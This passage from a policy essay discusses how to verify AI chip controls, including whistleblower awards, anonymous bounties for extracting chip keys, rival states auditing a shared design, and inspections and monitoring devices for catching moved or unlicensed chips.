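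The awards are large enough to encourage reporting even when the government is unlikely to collect the fine. The engineer in the earlier example needed $320,000 to report the flaw. If the award were $60 million, an engineer willing to gamble would need only a little over a 0.5% chance of being paid. But a company with no assets within reach of American courts might never pay anything. Congress could address that case by paying a fixed amount, say $1 million, for any flaw in use that officials confirm. The House version would let the award fund keep at least $100 million once enough fines had come in, which would cover 100 such payments.

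whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), written by lawyers who represent informants, lists the critics' main objections. Rewards may attract false tips and encourage staff to bypass internal compliance teams, and the agency may lack the people to sort through the reports. The last objection is particularly serious for flaws. The agency would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and a laboratory might need longer than that to confirm a physical attack.

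An owner's best defence is to tell as few people as possible. It could do the laboratory work in a country that punishes informants and let everyone else believe the chips were running normally. Moving chips secretly is harder, because freight companies, resellers and warehouse staff may all notice. The bill would therefore probably uncover more smuggling than secret laboratory work.

### Prizes for anyone who can prove a break

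An engineer who fears being identified might prefer a prize that anyone can claim anonymously. A maker could put an extra private key in each chip as a target and protect it the same way as the attestation key. Whoever extracted the extra key could use it to sign instructions on where to send the money. The signature would prove that the protection had failed, even if the finder never explained how.

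Anonymity greatly reduces the reward an insider would need to report a flaw. Most of the $320,000 that the example engineer needed was compensation for a 30% chance of losing three years' pay. If anonymity cut that chance to 5%, the engineer would need only $95,000, slightly less than Intel's top reward. A $10 million prize would be about 100 times that amount. The maker would have to set the money aside but would spend it only if someone won.

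The maker could also offer a larger prize for extracting keys from 50 chips than for extracting a key from one. A claim for the larger prize would show that the attack was cheap to repeat. Few academics could get hold of 50 chips, so this prize would mainly attract people who worked for owners.

*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian, Tramèr and Juels, 2018) goes further by proposing automatic bounties for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Several teams write the same program separately, and the contract runs all the versions together. If the versions disagree, the contract stops normal operation and pays a bounty to whoever exposed the disagreement. A thief has to find a flaw that makes every version fail in the same way, but breaking one version is enough to claim the bounty.

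The same idea could apply to Aarne and Petrie's paired security processors, which would lock the chip if they disagreed. Suppose the owner of 10,000 chips has secretly broken one processor and has a 10% chance of breaking each of the others. With two processors, keeping the first flaw secret is worth about $17.2 million. With three, the value falls to $1.7 million because the owner has two left to break, and with four it falls to $172,000. With the extra processors, a prize of a few million dollars could tempt even a large owner to report the first flaw.

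Those figures optimistically assume that breaking one processor doesn't help with breaking the next. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Extra processors also make the chip more expensive. A prize for making the processors disagree would give people a reason to try to lock chips, so the organisers would have to run the contest on spare chips.

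A finder could also prove that a flaw exists before revealing it, by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without showing why. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar et al., 2023) presents such proofs for known flaws in older versions of real software, including Heartbleed. The maker would know before paying that the flaw was real, and the finder could negotiate a price without worrying that the maker would read the report, reject it as out of scope and quietly fix the flaw.

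These proofs show what a program does when it runs, so they suit published firmware such as Caliptra's. They can't show that a laboratory attack works on a real chip, and a signature made with an extracted key is better evidence of that. Even for firmware, a proof may show less than a verifier needs, since the error might be impossible to exploit on a finished server.

Paying the winner is the hardest part to keep anonymous. An independent lawyer could check the winner's name against sanctions lists without revealing it to the maker, but an engineer in a hostile state might not trust the lawyer either. The prize could also go to a state laboratory that has finished using a flaw. In that case, the verifier would still learn that the chips were unreliable, but too late to prevent the cheating.

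A large owner could again respond by paying its engineers to keep quiet, but it could not easily tell which of them had broken the agreement. Each engineer would know that only the first to claim could win, and that any of the others might be about to claim.

### Rival states testing the same design

An AI treaty would need both sides to trust the chips, but governments may not trust tests run by a rival. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a fully open design in *Interim Report* that every party could audit. The AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a security processor, and any attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip. They were confident that some version could work, but unsure how secure it would be.

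They were also building a prototype for less than $5,000 a unit, so that other researchers could improve on it. The prototype wasn't meant to be fully secure, but at that price a university group could destroy several units for the cost of one data-centre chip. Baker and colleagues want companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a government contest to attack such designs before states depend on them. These organisations have the most experience of physical attacks, and states already fund many of them.

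Each state may keep secret any flaws it thinks its rival has missed. But even a dishonest state would probably report flaws it thinks its rival has also found, since keeping quiet about them would let the rival cheat too.

Such hoarding could even make it look as if no undiscovered flaws remain. Testers often estimate the total number of flaws by comparing two independent lists. If one side reports 20 flaws, the other reports 15, and ten are on both lists, the usual estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The two sides have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But if the second side hides the five that only it found, its list shrinks to the ten that both found. The estimate drops to 20, which is the number already reported, so the testers conclude that they have found every flaw.

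Exchanging sealed lists would make it harder for either side to hold back only the flaws the other had missed, because neither would know which those were. A neutral organiser could also plant flaws in the test copies without saying which were planted. A side that reported far fewer of the planted flaws than its rival would look incompetent or dishonest. To avoid suspicion, each side would have to report nearly everything it found, at least until it learned to recognise the planted flaws.

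Aarne and Petrie also suggest an arrangement that relies less on honesty, in which each bloc would build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each would want the enclosures it built to be as strong as possible, because its rival would be the one trying to open them. It could test them in its own laboratories and fix any flaws it found without sharing the results. Aarne and Petrie would not use this arrangement for the security processor, because the bloc that built it might hide a way to restrict its rival's chips.

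### Catching the use of an unknown flaw

A verifier could also depend less on anyone disclosing flaws by looking for the cheating itself, for example through the on-site audits that Huizenga's draft allows. If an owner has moved 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who checks 30 serial numbers at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. If only 100 are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for similar odds. These odds are the same whether the owner faked the chips' location with a flaw that nobody else knows about or just unplugged them.

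The visits have to be hard to predict. Rehman points out that the March version of the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would let an owner bring chips back before a scheduled visit, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. At an assumed $100,000 each, four visits a year to a site with 10,000 chips would cost $40 per chip, which is very little for a chip worth $30,000. However, a regulator would need many more inspectors if the chips were spread over hundreds of small sites.

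Counting chips doesn't detect those that are where they should be but running without a licence. Seals and tamper-evident enclosures can show whether someone has opened a server, which would expose many physical attacks even if inspectors didn't know how they worked. An owner could still practise opening and resealing enclosures on its spare units, and an attack through firmware alone would leave the seals intact.

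Baker and colleagues propose separate devices that watch what the chips do. These could detect activity even if the owner had disabled a chip's own meter, because the chip would still use electricity and move data. One kind would copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer could check it against the work the owner had declared. Another would measure power use or other physical signals to estimate the site's total computing. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work and check whether the remaining power use was plausible.

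Combining these devices with other checks would help. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it. In practice, some would fail together. For example, an owner whose staff were all loyal would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Researchers still have to work out how to tell a genuine workload from one designed to look genuine, and how much electricity a given workload should use. The analysis would probably need its own secure computers that both sides trust. Owners would also object to devices that monitor the data moving between their chips, because a leak could expose their AI models. Baker and colleagues also warn that, in the wrong hands, the system could concentrate information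 and power.

Monitoring also needs the cooperation of the owner, or at least of its government. A state can't hide its refusal to let monitors in, and that may give a verifier enough reason to stop further chip sales, but the chips the state already has will keep running. If the state does let the monitors in, they will sit in the owner's building for years, where its engineers can look for flaws in them too. The verifier would at least own the monitors, so it could swap some out without warning and check them for tampering in its own laboratory.
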